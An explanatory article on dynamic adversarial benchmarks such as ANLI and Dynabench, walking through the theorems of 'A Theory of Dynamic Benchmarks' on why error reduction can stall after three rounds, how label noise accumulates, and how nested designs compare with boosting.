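# "A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks" and the limits of repeated adversarial data collection

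## What dynamic benchmarks promised, 2019 to 2022

Dynamic benchmarks are AI tests in which people repeatedly look for a model's mistakes and add them to the data for the next model. The researchers who built them between 2019 and 2022 hoped the process would keep producing gains for as long as anyone ran it. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyzed the process mathematically and proved that three rounds can cut error sharply, but that later rounds may bring no further gain.

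### Benchmarks and why they wear out

A benchmark is a shared exam for AI models. Researchers choose a task, collect questions with known answers, and rank models by how many they answer correctly. The data are usually split into training data and test data. Developers fit a model to the training data, adjusting it until its answers match the recorded ones, and then score it on the test data, which it has not seen.

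Much of the work on dynamic benchmarks used natural language inference, or NLI. The model gets a short passage (the context) and a sentence (the hypothesis), and must label the pair as entailment if the context makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes it false, or neutral if it does neither. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) gives an example about melee weapons. According to the context, these are used for hand-to-hand fighting, unlike ranged weapons. The hypothesis is that they are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged fighting. The correct label is contradiction, but the model chose entailment.

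Benchmarks become less useful as they saturate. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a saturated benchmark as one where the top models score near the ceiling and are statistically indistinguishable. Writers around 2020 used the word more loosely, often to mean that models had matched human performance. By that measure, Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) reported that MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, took about 18 years to saturate. ImageNet, a test of recognising photographs, took about six, and the language test GLUE took about one.

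Nobody in the field thought that language understanding had been solved that year. Part of the problem was the data. Paid writers produce questions in predictable ways, and models learn the patterns. On one well-known NLI dataset, a model could do well by reading the hypothesis and ignoring the context. Nie and colleagues recount that in an early dataset of questions about pictures, "2" was the correct answer to 39% of the questions that began with "how many".

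Adversarial data collection is meant to attack this problem. People write or find examples that a given model gets wrong, and these become new data. A dynamic benchmark alternates such collection with model building, and one cycle of the two makes a round. (Researchers also apply the word "dynamic" to leaderboards that swap in fresh test questions from time to time, which is a different design.)

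### The loop, and three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Dynabench, a web platform that Facebook's AI researchers opened in September 2020, turned the idea into a standing service. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, and the launch post describe the same cycle:

1. The organisers choose one or more of the best current models as the target.
2. Annotators write examples meant to fool the target, and see its answer almost at once.
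3. Other people check the examples that fooled it, to make sure the annotator was right and the model wrong.
4. The organisers release the data, and developers use them both to test models and to train better ones.
5. When new models can handle most of the examples that beat the old ones, a new round opens with the new models as the target.

Adversarial NLI (ANLI) came before the platform and served as its template. Nie and colleagues hired writers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each writer got a context and a label, such as "contradiction", and had to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. The writer saw the model's probability for each label and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.

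The target model changed each round. In the first round, it was BERT, a language model from Google that the team trained on two large existing NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI. In the second, they used the stronger RoBERTa and added a fact-checking dataset and the first round's examples to the training data. They also trained several copies and picked one at random at each turn, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. In the third, they added the second round's examples to the RoBERTa models' training data and expanded the contexts, which had all come from Wikipedia, to include news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to guides.

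| Round | Target | Training examples added | Test examples | Confirmed error rate | Mean tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.33% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa models | 45,460 | 1,000 | 8.07% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa models, retrained | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.60% | 6.4 |

The confirmed error rate is the share of all collected examples that the model got wrong and whose labels human checkers confirmed. Two checkers looked at each apparent error. If both agreed with the writer's label, the example was kept. If they split, a third person broke the tie. The melee-weapon item was kept this way, with two votes for contradiction and one for neutral.

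The training and test sets had different selection rules. The training set included examples the model had answered correctly, which nobody had checked. The test set contained only confirmed errors, some of them from writers whose work never entered the training data. This design guaranteed a low score for the target model. BERT got every item in the first round's test set wrong because only items it had already gotten wrong were included.

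By the team's own measures, the loop worked. Models became harder to fool, and although the error rate rose slightly in the third round, on Wikipedia contexts alone it fell to 6.92%. RoBERTa, trained on all the data, scored 73.8% on the first round's test, 48.9% on the second's and 44.4% on the third's, where guessing would give about 33%. But a version of RoBERTa that never saw the contexts scored 46.3% on the second test and 42.8% on the third. Nie and colleagues took this to mean that the tests were very hard, but it also makes RoBERTa's 48.9% and 44.4% weak evidence of inference from the context.

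### What the builders claimed

Nie and colleagues wanted a benchmark that would outlast its predecessors. They called ANLI a "moving post", in contrast to a fixed benchmark "that will eventually saturate", and ended their paper by noting that if ANLI did saturate quickly, "we will always be able to collect a new round". The launch post for Dynabench made the stronger claim that the "process cannot saturate", although it also described the platform as a scientific experiment. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) simply describes the platform's tasks as ones that "avoid saturation" because crowdworkers keep confronting the best models. By then, Dynabench had run 38 rounds of data collection and gathered 559,229 examples.

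Kiela and colleagues made a claim about the models as well as the test. They wrote that, as long as evaluation takes earlier rounds into account, "any model biases will be fixed in the limit by annotators exploiting vulnerabilities". "In the limit" means as the number of rounds grows without end. The reasoning is roughly that a bias shows up as a pattern of errors, which annotators have a reason to find and exploit while it lasts. Their examples go into the data, the next model learns from them, and the annotators have to look elsewhere.

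This is plausible, but it assumes that the next model learns from the new examples and still gets right what earlier models got right. The claim about models is also separate from the claim about the test, because a benchmark could keep yielding new errors forever simply because the models had stopped improving.

### The objections of 2021

The Dynabench paper acknowledges this kind of loss as one of the risks. Annotators might concentrate on one weakness, the next model might fix it but forget something older, and researchers would keep returning to the same problems while they believed they were advancing. Kiela and colleagues called this cyclical "progress". They recommended testing every model on all rounds so far and on any good static test set, perhaps with more weight on recent rounds, and compared this to the way a software team keeps its old tests when it writes new ones.

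That advice would expose forgetting but not prevent it. For prevention, they pointed to research on continual learning, which studies how models can learn new material without losing the old. ANLI's results were somewhat reassuring, at least over a short run. BERT's score on the first round's test was 57.3% after training on two rounds of data and 57.2% after three. RoBERTa's rose from 68.7% to 71.2% and then 73.8% as rounds accumulated. In both cases, the earlier data stayed in the training set.

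Kiela and colleagues also acknowledged "a real risk" that the data would become unnatural. Sentences that paid annotators write to trick a model are not a representative sample of how people use language. An earlier question-answering study by Max Bartolo and colleagues had found that training on adversarial questions alone made models worse at ordinary ones, while training on a mixture preserved performance on both. Kiela and colleagues therefore advised mixing the two kinds of data and using naturally occurring text where possible. In the platform's sentiment task, annotators who edited a real review produced more varied sentences than those who wrote from scratch.

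A related difficulty is that the data depend on which model was in the loop. The paper's remedy was to attack several different models at once, though it acknowledged that this offered no guarantee for models that did not exist yet. The remedy assumed that current models, taken together, were already good enough for their mistakes to be informative about later ones.

Adversarial examples also cost more to collect. According to figures the team gathered from other researchers, an ANLI example cost about $1.00 to obtain and validate, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. ANLI cost more because many attempts fail to fool the model, and those that succeed need checking. The team expected costs to rise as models grew more robust. They argued that the benchmarks might still be good value if they lasted longer, so the economic case depends on the claim about saturation.

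For the state of play in 2021 they reported validated error rates on the first four tasks, meaning human-confirmed model errors as a share of all examples collected:

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

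Kiela and colleagues took these numbers as proof that the field was "far from solved", but warned against comparing tasks because the interfaces and target models differed. The difference between the NLI figure and ANLI's rate of 9.52% over three rounds also doesn't show that models got worse in between. The table is a snapshot, so it doesn't show a trend. The paper's best evidence of one came from hate speech, where the target model's error rate fell over four rounds and the last model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate suite of diagnostic tests.

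### Two trials with human annotators

None of this settled whether adversarial data make better training material than ordinary data collected with the same care. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested this in a randomized study. The task was to answer a question by marking a span of text in a short Wikipedia passage. Of the study's 984 workers, 741 wrote questions. The researchers randomly assigned these writers to three groups: one tried to fool BERT, one tried to fool a similar model, ELECTRA, and one wrote questions with no model present. All three groups drew on the same pool of 10,000 passages and received the same base pay, but the adversarial groups also earned a $0.15 bonus for each question that fooled the model. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

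From the results, the team built three training sets of matched size for each comparison, with about 11,300 questions per set for BERT and 14,600 for ELECTRA. One set held only questions that had fooled the model, another held a random sample of questions from the same adversarial writers, whether or not they had fooled it, and the third held ordinary questions. The team then trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set.

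Adversarial training data usually helped on adversarial tests. For instance, on questions that other annotators had written to fool RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT gave exactly the right answer 21.9% of the time, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. But on nine of 12 datasets from other sources, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions, and on six of those nine the gap exceeded ten points. On biomedical questions, it scored 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled BERT, 30.3% after a random sample of questions from adversarial writers, and 35.1% after ordinary questions.

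Training only on the questions the model got wrong usually did more harm than training on everything the adversarial writers had produced. The writers' incentives had also changed what they asked about. In samples of 100 questions from the BERT comparison, 11 of the questions the model got wrong and 18 of those drawn at random from the full adversarial set required numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of the ordinary questions. The adversarial sets also had fewer questions about who and when. Adding the original training data narrowed the gap but did not always close it, which partly supports the advice to mix adversarial and ordinary data.

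The randomization makes this strong evidence about a single round, but it provides no evidence about later rounds because the target models never changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round was too few and ran twenty rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*.

To make 20 rounds feasible, the team narrowed the task. They took ten paragraphs from old books on Project Gutenberg and asked for hypotheses about only those paragraphs, with two possible labels instead of three. Three separate groups of workers each wrote 550 hypotheses per round, for a total of 11,000 per group. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout, and the third tried to fool a RoBERTa model that the team retrained after every round on everything the group had written so far. The team kept an example only if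 three out of three checkers, or four out of five, agreed on its label. That left between 6,911 and 7,684 examples per group.

Experts wrote the test set of 1,000 varied examples about the same ten paragraphs, with no model in the loop. The team later dropped 21 examples as unclear. Because the test set was written without a model, the adversarial data could not do better merely by resembling it.

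After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data was still ahead, but by round twenty the order had reversed. The model trained on data from the updated loop reached 84.4%, with 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. The model trained on data from attacks on the unchanging model scored in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. ALBERT, a different model, also did better with the updated loop's data, scoring 85.8% compared with 83.1% with ordinary data. Wallace and colleagues attributed the gain to variety, since the updated loop's examples had a wider range of word combinations and more complex syntax, and their labels were harder to guess from the hypothesis alone.

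This is the best empirical support for the promise of dynamic benchmarks, and Kiela (2022) presented it under the heading "A virtuous cycle" in the talk *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*. It has two limits. First, on two tests outside the ten paragraphs, the twenty-round models did about as well as the study's starting model, whichever data they had trained on. Unlike in the question-answering trial, adversarial data did no harm on these tests, but they did not improve general skill at the task either. Second, the team stopped at twenty rounds because validation scores had begun to level off. Even with some 700 training examples per paragraph, the best model was still almost nine points below the 93.2% that people achieved.

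A curve like that could flatten for several reasons. Annotators may run out of things to write about ten paragraphs, or RoBERTa may have reached the limit of what it could learn. The loop itself might also have a ceiling, in which case more annotators and more money would not help. A live experiment can hardly separate these explanations, and each extra round costs more than the last. Shirali and colleagues, who credit a 2021 critique by Samuel Bowman and George Dahl as their inspiration, turned to mathematics instead. They first asked whether a dynamic benchmark can be designed so that models keep improving over many rounds.

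## The formal model and why progress can stall after three rounds

Shirali and colleagues modelled a dynamic benchmark as a few operations on probability distributions. A distribution here is a collection of cases whose weights add up to 100%. The underlying distribution, D, contains all the cases of interest, weighted by how much each counts. The starting distribution, D₀, is the data available before any adversarial collection. It may miss parts of D or weight them badly, but it contains nothing outside D.

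Each case has two possible answers, one of which is right. A classifier is a rule that answers every case, and its error set is the set of cases it gets wrong. Its risk on a distribution is the share of the distribution's weight that falls in its error set, so a classifier with a risk of 2% on D is wrong on cases that make up 2% of D's weight. Model builders choose from a fixed family of classifiers, such as all possible parameter settings of one neural network.

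### The sequential design

"A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks" models current practice as a sequential design called a path dynamic benchmark. Numbering starts at zero, so h₀ is the first model and h₂ is the third.

1. Builders fit h₀ to D₀. They may leave some error, but no more than a tolerance ε.
2. Annotators collect the mistakes of h₀. They return every case in D that it gets wrong, in the proportions those cases have in D.
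3. Organisers mix these mistakes with D₀ to make the next dataset, D₁.
4. Builders fit h₁ to D₁, again within ε, and annotators collect its mistakes. From then on, each dataset Dₜ mixes D₀ with the error sets of all the earlier models.
5. When the rounds end, the output is a majority vote of all the models.

With equal weights, D₂ is one third D₀, one third the mistakes of h₀ and one third the mistakes of h₁. The weights can also differ, as in ANLI, whose later rounds were larger.

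Much of the formal model is idealized. Annotators and model builders work with whole distributions, which amounts to unlimited data, so no model fails because its training sample was too small. Annotators find every mistake and label it correctly. At least one classifier in the family answers every case correctly. Builders meet the same error tolerance on every mixture, however unusual. The benchmark is judged by a vote of all its models, although real projects mostly train one new model on the accumulated data.

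The authors think these assumptions make their negative result more worrying. If progress can stall even with competent builders and perfect annotators, a real benchmark faces the same limit plus any mistakes its staff make. They also concede that the same assumptions may make their positive result less useful in practice than it seems.

The argument is sound for the data, the annotators and the perfect classifier, but weaker for the tolerance. A fixed ε is generous because builders meet it on any data, but it also means they never get better at fitting, and in the negative theorem their remaining errors can be the most harmful ones. If their tolerance shrank over the years, the error floor would be lower.

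### Why the target is below ε

If D₀ already matches D, the first model has a risk of at most ε before any adversarial examples are collected. Ending at ε after ten rounds would not improve on that bound, so "A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks" studies how far below ε the loop can reduce the risk.

Small remaining errors matter in practice too. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from 15 popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguous questions. They found that the leading language models of the time still failed on simple tasks, including elementary-school math word problems, and that errors in the original labels had hidden those failures.

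### Builders who make no avoidable mistakes

The easiest case is ε = 0, where builders perfectly fit whatever data they have. The first model gets all of D₀ right, so any mistakes it makes are on cases outside D₀. Annotators find those mistakes and organisers add them to D₁. The next model gets all of D₁ right, so any mistakes it makes must be new.

It follows that no two models are wrong on the same case. At most one of the first three models is wrong on any given case, so their majority vote is always right. This is Proposition 3.2, and it holds however little of D the starting data covered.

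Single models do less well than the vote, which needs three rounds to be perfect. Lemma 3.1 shows that at most 1/α models can have a risk above α, because each of them makes new mistakes on more than α of D's total weight, and these mistakes can't add up to more than 100%. For α = 5%, that means at most 20 models over any number of rounds. But they can occur in any round, so the latest model could be one of them. A corollary instead covers a model picked at random from a long run. Being 95% sure that its risk is 5% or less takes 400 rounds.

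### Three rounds with a tolerance

When ε is above zero, the models can make some of the same mistakes. A majority vote of three models is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong, so its risk is at most the sum of the three pairwise overlaps between their error sets. The proof of Theorem 3.4 bounds each overlap, assuming equal weights in the mixtures.

Half of the training data for h₁ is D₀ and the other half is the mistakes of h₀. The error of h₁ averaged over the two halves is at most ε, so even if all its errors fall in one half, its error rate on that half is at most 2ε. It therefore repeats at most a fraction 2ε of the mistakes of h₀. The third model, h₂, trains on three equal parts, so its error rate on any one part is at most 3ε.

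These limits apply to D₀, while the goal is low risk on D. The paper relates the two risks using a distance between the distributions, written here as Δ. Δ measures how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers in the family can change when D replaces D₀. Since the correct answers also come from a classifier in the family, a model's risk on D exceeds its risk on D₀ by at most Δ.

An overlap is the earlier model's risk multiplied by the share of its mistakes that the later model repeats. Every entry below is an upper limit.

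| Pair | Earlier model's risk on D | Share repeated | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ and h₁ | ε + Δ | 2ε | 2ε² + 2εΔ |
| h₀ and h₂ | ε + Δ | 3ε | 3ε² + 3εΔ |
| h₁ and h₂ | 2ε + Δ | 3ε | 6ε² + 3εΔ |

The overlaps add up to **11ε² + 8εΔ**, which is the theorem's limit on the risk of the vote.

If the starting data match D exactly, Δ is zero and the gain can be large. With a tolerance ε of 1%, the vote's risk is at most 0.11%, and with a tolerance of 5%, it is at most 2.75%. At 10%, the bound is 11%, which is worse than the bound for the first model alone. The two bounds are equal at ε = 1/11, or about 9.1%. Above that, the vote may still do well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

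Language models of the period may not have been below that point. Kiela and colleagues noted that GPT-3, given only a few examples, scored barely above random guessing on ANLI. That score doesn't measure ε, because ε assumes unlimited training data. Still, staying under 9.1% error on mixtures made largely of earlier models' mistakes would be difficult.

A poor starting distribution weakens the result further. With ε at 5% and Δ at 10%, the limit is 6.75%. That is lower than the 15% that the same reasoning guarantees for the first model on D, but it is no longer below ε. Better fitting helps less because the second term shrinks only in proportion to ε. With ε at 1% and Δ at 20%, the vote's limit is 1.71%, nearly all of it due to the poor starting distribution.

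### A run that stops improving

Three rounds can reduce the error from roughly ε to roughly ε², but more rounds are not guaranteed to reduce it further. Theorem 3.5 shows that for any number of rounds from three upward, and any choice of mixing weights, there is an underlying distribution on which the models can follow every rule of the sequential design while their vote, however it is weighted, keeps a risk of at least ε²/8.

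The proof constructs such a run, which needs 3,200 cases of equal weight when ε = 5%. For simplicity, we assume here that D₀ equals D, and we number the cases.

- h₀ is wrong on cases 1 to 40.
- h₁ is wrong on case 1 and cases 41 to 79.
- h₂ is wrong on case 1 and cases 80 to 118.

Later models continue the pattern. Each is wrong on 40 cases, of which 39 are new and one is case 1.

All of these models meet the 5% tolerance. On D₀, each model gets 40 of 3,200 cases wrong, or 1.25%. On the mistakes of any earlier model, it gets only case 1 wrong, which is one in 40, or 2.5%. Its training data are a mixture of these parts, so its error on them can't exceed 2.5% whatever the weights. Annotators report case 1 in every round and the organisers never discard it, but a builder can meet the tolerance without fixing it.

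The pattern uses new cases for 40 rounds and then reuses old models. The forty-first model can be an exact copy of h₀, even though the training data now contain every mistake h₀ made, because with equal weights those mistakes are only one of 41 parts. Getting all of them wrong adds 2.44 percentage points of error, the other 39 error sets add 2.38, and D₀ adds 0.03. The total is 4.85%, just within the tolerance. In the next round h₁ can return, then h₂, and the cycle can continue forever.

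Unequal weights don't prevent this. The proof reuses whichever old model's error set currently has the least weight, counting earlier repeats. There are 40 different error sets, so the lightest has at most 2.5% of the total weight. Everything else contributes at most another 2.5%.

Every model in the run gets case 1 wrong, and so does every possible vote among them. The vote's risk is therefore at least ε²/8, or 1 in 3,200 (about 0.03%). With equal weights throughout, the vote reaches exactly that risk after three rounds and remains there after 3,000 rounds.

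About half of the 3,200 cases are not used in the run, but they let the construction work even when D₀ weights the cases unevenly. The proof places the models' mistakes on the cases that D₀ weights least. Since the 1,600 cases left over each weigh at least as much, any 40 of the lighter cases make up at most 2.5% of D₀.

### Why heavier weights on old mistakes don't help

An organiser who saw case 1 come back every round would want to give it more weight, but the sequential design can only change the weight of a whole error set. Case 1 makes up 2.5% of every error set and even less of D₀, so no mixture of them can give it more than 2.5%, half of what builders may ignore. To give it more, the organiser would have to compare the error sets and put extra weight on what they have in common.

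Boosting, an older technique that combines many mediocre classifiers into an accurate one, has more freedom in what each model trains on. The original method, from Schapire's *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990), also uses a vote of three models. The second model trains on a distribution where the first is right half the time, and the third trains only on cases where the first two disagree. If each model has an error of at most α on its own training distribution, the vote has an error of at most 3α² − 2α³, which is 0.725% for α = 5%.

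Schapire then applied the method to its own output, with the vote taking the place of the first model. Half the weight in the next training distribution now falls on the vote's mistakes. In the 3,200-case example the vote has only one mistake, so case 1 would carry half the weight and a builder with a 5% tolerance would have to get it right. Repeating the procedure can push the error as low as anyone likes. (Shirali and colleagues' nested design also attacks votes, though it mixes error sets in a different way.)

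This freedom requires fresh cases from the underlying distribution D, with correct answers, that can be sorted by how several models respond. Shirali and colleagues examined a related method that reweights each case separately and adds every new classifier to a single combined model. Its risk after t updates is at most exp(−(1 − 2ε)²t/2). With ε at 5%, this bound is about 0.03% after 20 updates, the same as the floor in the example, and it keeps falling with more updates. But they judged the method impractical, because computing the new weights means summing over every possible case, and a benchmark may have no way to sample from D.

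### How much the theorem proves

Theorem 3.5 proves that progress can stall, but not that it does so in every run or even in most. In the example, builders could have found a perfect classifier in any round, but the rules didn't require them to look for it. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary of research by Hardt's group, rightly states only that progress "can stall after a few iterations". How often models make the kind of overlapping mistakes that cause a stall is an empirical question, which "A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks" explores with simulations.

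The paper also calls three rounds optimal, which here means optimal up to a constant factor. When Δ is zero, the risk after three rounds is guaranteed to be at most 11ε², while no number of rounds can guarantee a risk below ε²/8. The first bound is 88 times the second. At a tolerance of 5%, the bounds are 2.75% and about 0.03%. More rounds might reduce the risk within that range, but they can't improve the ε² to ε³ or anything smaller for every possible run.

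Theorem 3.5 assumes a very flexible family of classifiers, so one might object that real models can't make mistakes arranged so conveniently. The family must be able to produce every possible pattern of answers on some set of 8/ε² cases, which is 3,200 cases for a 5% tolerance. The largest number of cases for which a family can do this is its VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility.

Theorem C.2, in the paper's appendix, reaches the same floor with a family whose VC dimension is at most four, so great flexibility isn't necessary. The cases lie along a number line, and each classifier gives one answer inside two intervals and the other answer everywhere else. Two intervals are enough because each model's mistakes consist of the shared case and one unbroken run of others. The theorem also assumes that D₀ ranks the cases by weight in the same order as D. It covers only one specially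 chosen family, so some other simple family might still get below the floor.

### The latest model on its own

These guarantees apply only to the vote. A team that trains a new model each round and discards the old ones gets a much weaker guarantee. With equal weights, D₀ makes up 1/(t + 1) of the data for hₜ, and all of the model's permitted error could fall there. Its risk on D₀ may then be as high as (t + 1)ε. For a tolerance of 5%, the limit is 5% for the first model, 10% for the second, 15% for the third and 100% for the twentieth.

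The same arithmetic applies to each old error set. The old data stay in the mixture, but each part counts for less as the mixture grows, so the model can forget it. Organisers could keep the model's risk on D₀ to at most 2ε by always giving D₀ half the weight, but the error sets would then share the other half and lose weight faster.

These are worst cases, and ANLI's models showed no such loss over three rounds. Still, the models that return in the 3,200-case example are a precise case of the cyclical "progress" that Kiela and colleagues had warned about, even though all the old data is still in the training set. Scoring models on every past round, as they advised, would expose the cycle, because the returning h₀ gets about 95% of the whole mixture right but 0% of its own old error set.

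A benchmark could go further and require every model to meet the tolerance on each past round separately. That would prevent a return to h₀, but it wouldn't fix case 1, because case 1 makes up only 2.5% of each round's mistakes.

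## Label noise, nested data collection and the simulations

The 3,200-case run stalls even though every label in it is correct. Real datasets also contain label noise, meaning cases whose recorded answers are wrong or arbitrary, for instance because annotators disagree. Shirali and colleagues proved that the sequential design collects these cases far out of proportion to their number.

### Cases with no right answer

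Suppose the labels for a share δ of the underlying distribution D are coin flips and the other labels are correct. Every model then gets half of the noisy cases wrong, so annotators looking for mistakes will keep finding noisy cases. By Theorem 3.6, if δ is larger than the tolerance ε, these cases make up at least a constant share of the data for a number of rounds proportional to δ/ε.

Suppose δ = 10%, ε = 1% and D₀ equals D. The first model, h₀, is wrong on half of the noisy cases, or 5% of D. Its avoidable mistakes, which are on correctly labeled cases, add at most another 1%, so noisy cases make up at least five sixths of the mistakes the annotators return. The next dataset, D₁, is half D₀ and half those mistakes, so at least about 47% of it is noisy.

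In later rounds D₀ has less weight, so models may make more avoidable mistakes on it, and the guaranteed share of noise among new mistakes falls. Continuing the same calculation with equal weights gives these minimums:

| Dataset | Noise in the newest mistakes | Noise in the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| D₀ | – | 10% |
| D₁ | 83% | 47% |
| D₂ | 71% | 55% |
| D₃ | 63% | 57% |
| D₅ | 50% | 55% |
| D₁₀ | 33% | 48% |

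The published proof simplifies these sums and arrives at a much weaker guarantee. At round δ/ε, the tenth here, the guarantee is only 1/18, or 5.6%, which is less than the noise in the starting data.

Better model building increases the share of noise in the collected data. With ε = 0, every mistake that annotators find is noise, and the noisy share rises to 55% in D₁, 70% in D₂ and 91% in D₉. Without noise, the same model building would have produced a perfect vote after three rounds.

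The theorem is about the data, but it also implies harm to the models. Without noise, a tolerance ε of 1% lets h₁ repeat at most 2% of h₀'s mistakes. With 10% noise, h₀'s avoidable mistakes may make up only a twelfth of D₁, so the same tolerance lets h₁ repeat up to 12% of them.

One step in the proof is loose because it treats each label on a noisy case as an independent coin flip, but annotators return only the copies whose labels contradict the model. The next model can learn those labels by reversing the previous model's predictions on cases that have no correct answer. The figures in the table still hold if the classifier family is flexible enough to label the noisy cases in any pattern without losing accuracy elsewhere.

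The theorem leaves out label checking, which real projects do. When the label really is a coin flip, the checking rule that Nie and colleagues used for ANLI would let half of the noisy cases through. Both checkers would back the writer in a quarter of cases, and in another quarter the checkers would split and a tie-breaker would back the writer. Noise would still make up at least 71% of the first batch of mistakes.

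Wallace and colleagues used a stricter rule, and their discards give a rough idea of the effect with human writers. They discarded 37% of the hypotheses from the group attacking the updated model and 30% of those from the group working without a model. The theorem predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is modest, and the discards also include spam and garbled sentences. Few real disagreements are evenly split, so the theorem probably overstates the problem for a carefully checked benchmark.

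### Attacking the vote

The paper's other design, the hierarchical dynamic benchmark, returns to correct labels and tries to get below the ε² barrier. It nests three sequential runs of three rounds each:

1. The first run starts from D₀ and produces h₀, h₁ and h₂. Their majority vote is g₀.
2. Annotators collect the mistakes of g₀, and organisers mix them with D₀. A second run starts from this mixture and produces a second vote, g₁.
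3. Annotators collect the mistakes of g₁. A third run starts from D₀ and the mistakes of both votes, and produces g₂.
4. The output is a majority vote of g₀, g₁ and g₂.

The runs have to happen in this order. If two teams worked separately, their annotators might find the same weaknesses twice.

The gain comes from collecting the vote's mistakes, which are the mistakes several models share. In the 3,200-case example, the vote's only mistake is case 1, which would make up half of the data for h₃ and at least a fifth of the data for each later model.

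ANLI and Dynabench instead attacked several models at once. In ANLI, an example counted as a success if it fooled one copy of the model, even if the other copies would have answered it correctly.

Theorem 4.1 bounds the final error in the same way as the three-round theorem, by adding up the overlaps between pairs. With D₀ equal to D and equal weights, the upper limits are:

| Pair | Earlier vote's risk | Share repeated | Overlap |
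|---|---|---|---|
| g₀ and g₁ | 11ε² | 9ε | 99ε³ |
| g₀ and g₂ | 11ε² | 12ε | 132ε³ |
| g₁ and g₂ | 26ε² | 12ε | 312ε³ |

The total is 543ε³. If D₀ differs from D by a distance Δ, the limit rises by 300ε²Δ. The second vote has a worse limit than the first because its models are trained on more kinds of data, so each kind gets less weight.

The large constant matters at realistic tolerances:

| Tolerance ε | Limit after three rounds, 11ε² | Limit after nine nested rounds, 543ε³ |
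|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0011% | 0.00005% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.054% |
| 2% | 0.44% | 0.43% |
| 5% | 2.75% | 6.79% |

At a tolerance of 1%, tripling the number of rounds halves the guaranteed limit on error. Above about 2%, the nested limit is the weaker of the two, and above 4.3% it is worse than the limit for h₀ alone. This is partly because the proof overestimates the error. The "share repeated" column adds the repeat rates of three models, but a majority vote repeats a mistake only if at least two of them do. Accounting for this halves the nested limit to 271.5ε³ and raises the 2% threshold to about 4%.

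Shirali and colleagues say that the nested design "guarantees strictly more progress" than the sequential one. The published bounds show this only when the tolerance ε is under about 0.023%. When ε is 1%, the lower bound on error for a long sequential run is ε²/8, or 0.00125%, far below the nested design's upper bound of 0.054%. At any tolerance a real team is likely to reach, the bounds don't show which design has the better worst case.

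### Why nine rounds reach ε³ and not ε⁴

One layer turns an error of ε into roughly ε², but a second layer does not always square it again. Theorem 4.2 gives a nested run whose final error is at least ε³/2. With ε = 5%, the construction needs 16,000 cases of equal weight, and every model is wrong on 400 of them.

The first three models all get cases 1 to 20 wrong, so these are the mistakes of g₀. Each model in the second run gets 19 of these right but still misses case 1. The second-run models also share 19 new mistakes, so g₁ is wrong on 20 cases too. The third run repeats the pattern. Case 1 makes up 5% of each batch of 20 mistakes collected from a vote, which is just within the tolerance. All three votes get case 1 wrong, and the final error is 1 in 16,000, or 0.00625%.

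The second run fails to fix case 1 because the design has annotators return the mistakes of h₃ in the proportions they have in D, where case 1 is one mistake in 400. The next model can then get case 1 wrong again. The run's starting data are half D₀ and half the mistakes of g₀, so case 1 carries about 2.5% of the weight, and on those data it accounts for two thirds of the error of h₃. If annotators instead returned mistakes in the proportions of the starting data, the three-round theorem would apply to the whole second run, and the overlap between g₀ and g₁ would be of order ε⁴.

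The recursive method in Schapire's 1990 paper works that way and does square the error at each level. For models with a 1% error, its limit is about 0.03% with three models and 0.00003% with nine. The nested design's limit with nine models is about 2,000 times higher.

As with the sequential design, the bad run can occur even with a simple family of classifiers. Theorem C.3 proves the same ε³/2 floor using three intervals on a number line, a family whose VC dimension is at most six, again provided that D₀ ranks cases by weight in the same order as D. More layers might lower the floor further, but each one triples the number of rounds. A third layer would need 27 rounds, and the longest trial Shirali and colleagues knew of had 20.

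### Updating the model instead of the dataset

Boosting avoids the error floor altogether, but it can require many fresh labelled cases from D. For a target error of 0.1%, the original version of Schapire's method can draw up to 4,000 cases on average for each one it keeps. Using human annotators to look for mistakes is partly a way to avoid drawing so many.

An appendix to "A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks" develops two related methods that retain information from earlier rounds in a single growing model instead of in the dataset. The model gives each case a score, the sign of which is the model's answer, and each round adds a new classifier to the score.

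In the version based on hinge loss, annotators return the cases that the model gets wrong or gets right by too small a margin. Builders fit a new classifier to those cases alone and add it to the model with a small weight. The combined model converges to the correct answers, but the bound on its error is proportional to |X|/t², where |X| is the number of possible cases and t is the number of updates. This bound is useless for sentences or photographs because the number of possible cases is so large.

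The other version uses exponential loss, as in the boosting algorithm AdaBoost. Each round increases the weight of the cases that the latest classifier got wrong until they make up half the total weight. In the 3,200-case example, the 40 mistakes of h₀ would share that half, so case 1 would have 1.25% of the total. If h₁ missed it as well, its weight would rise to at least 12.5%, and a builder with a 5% tolerance would have to fix it in the third round.

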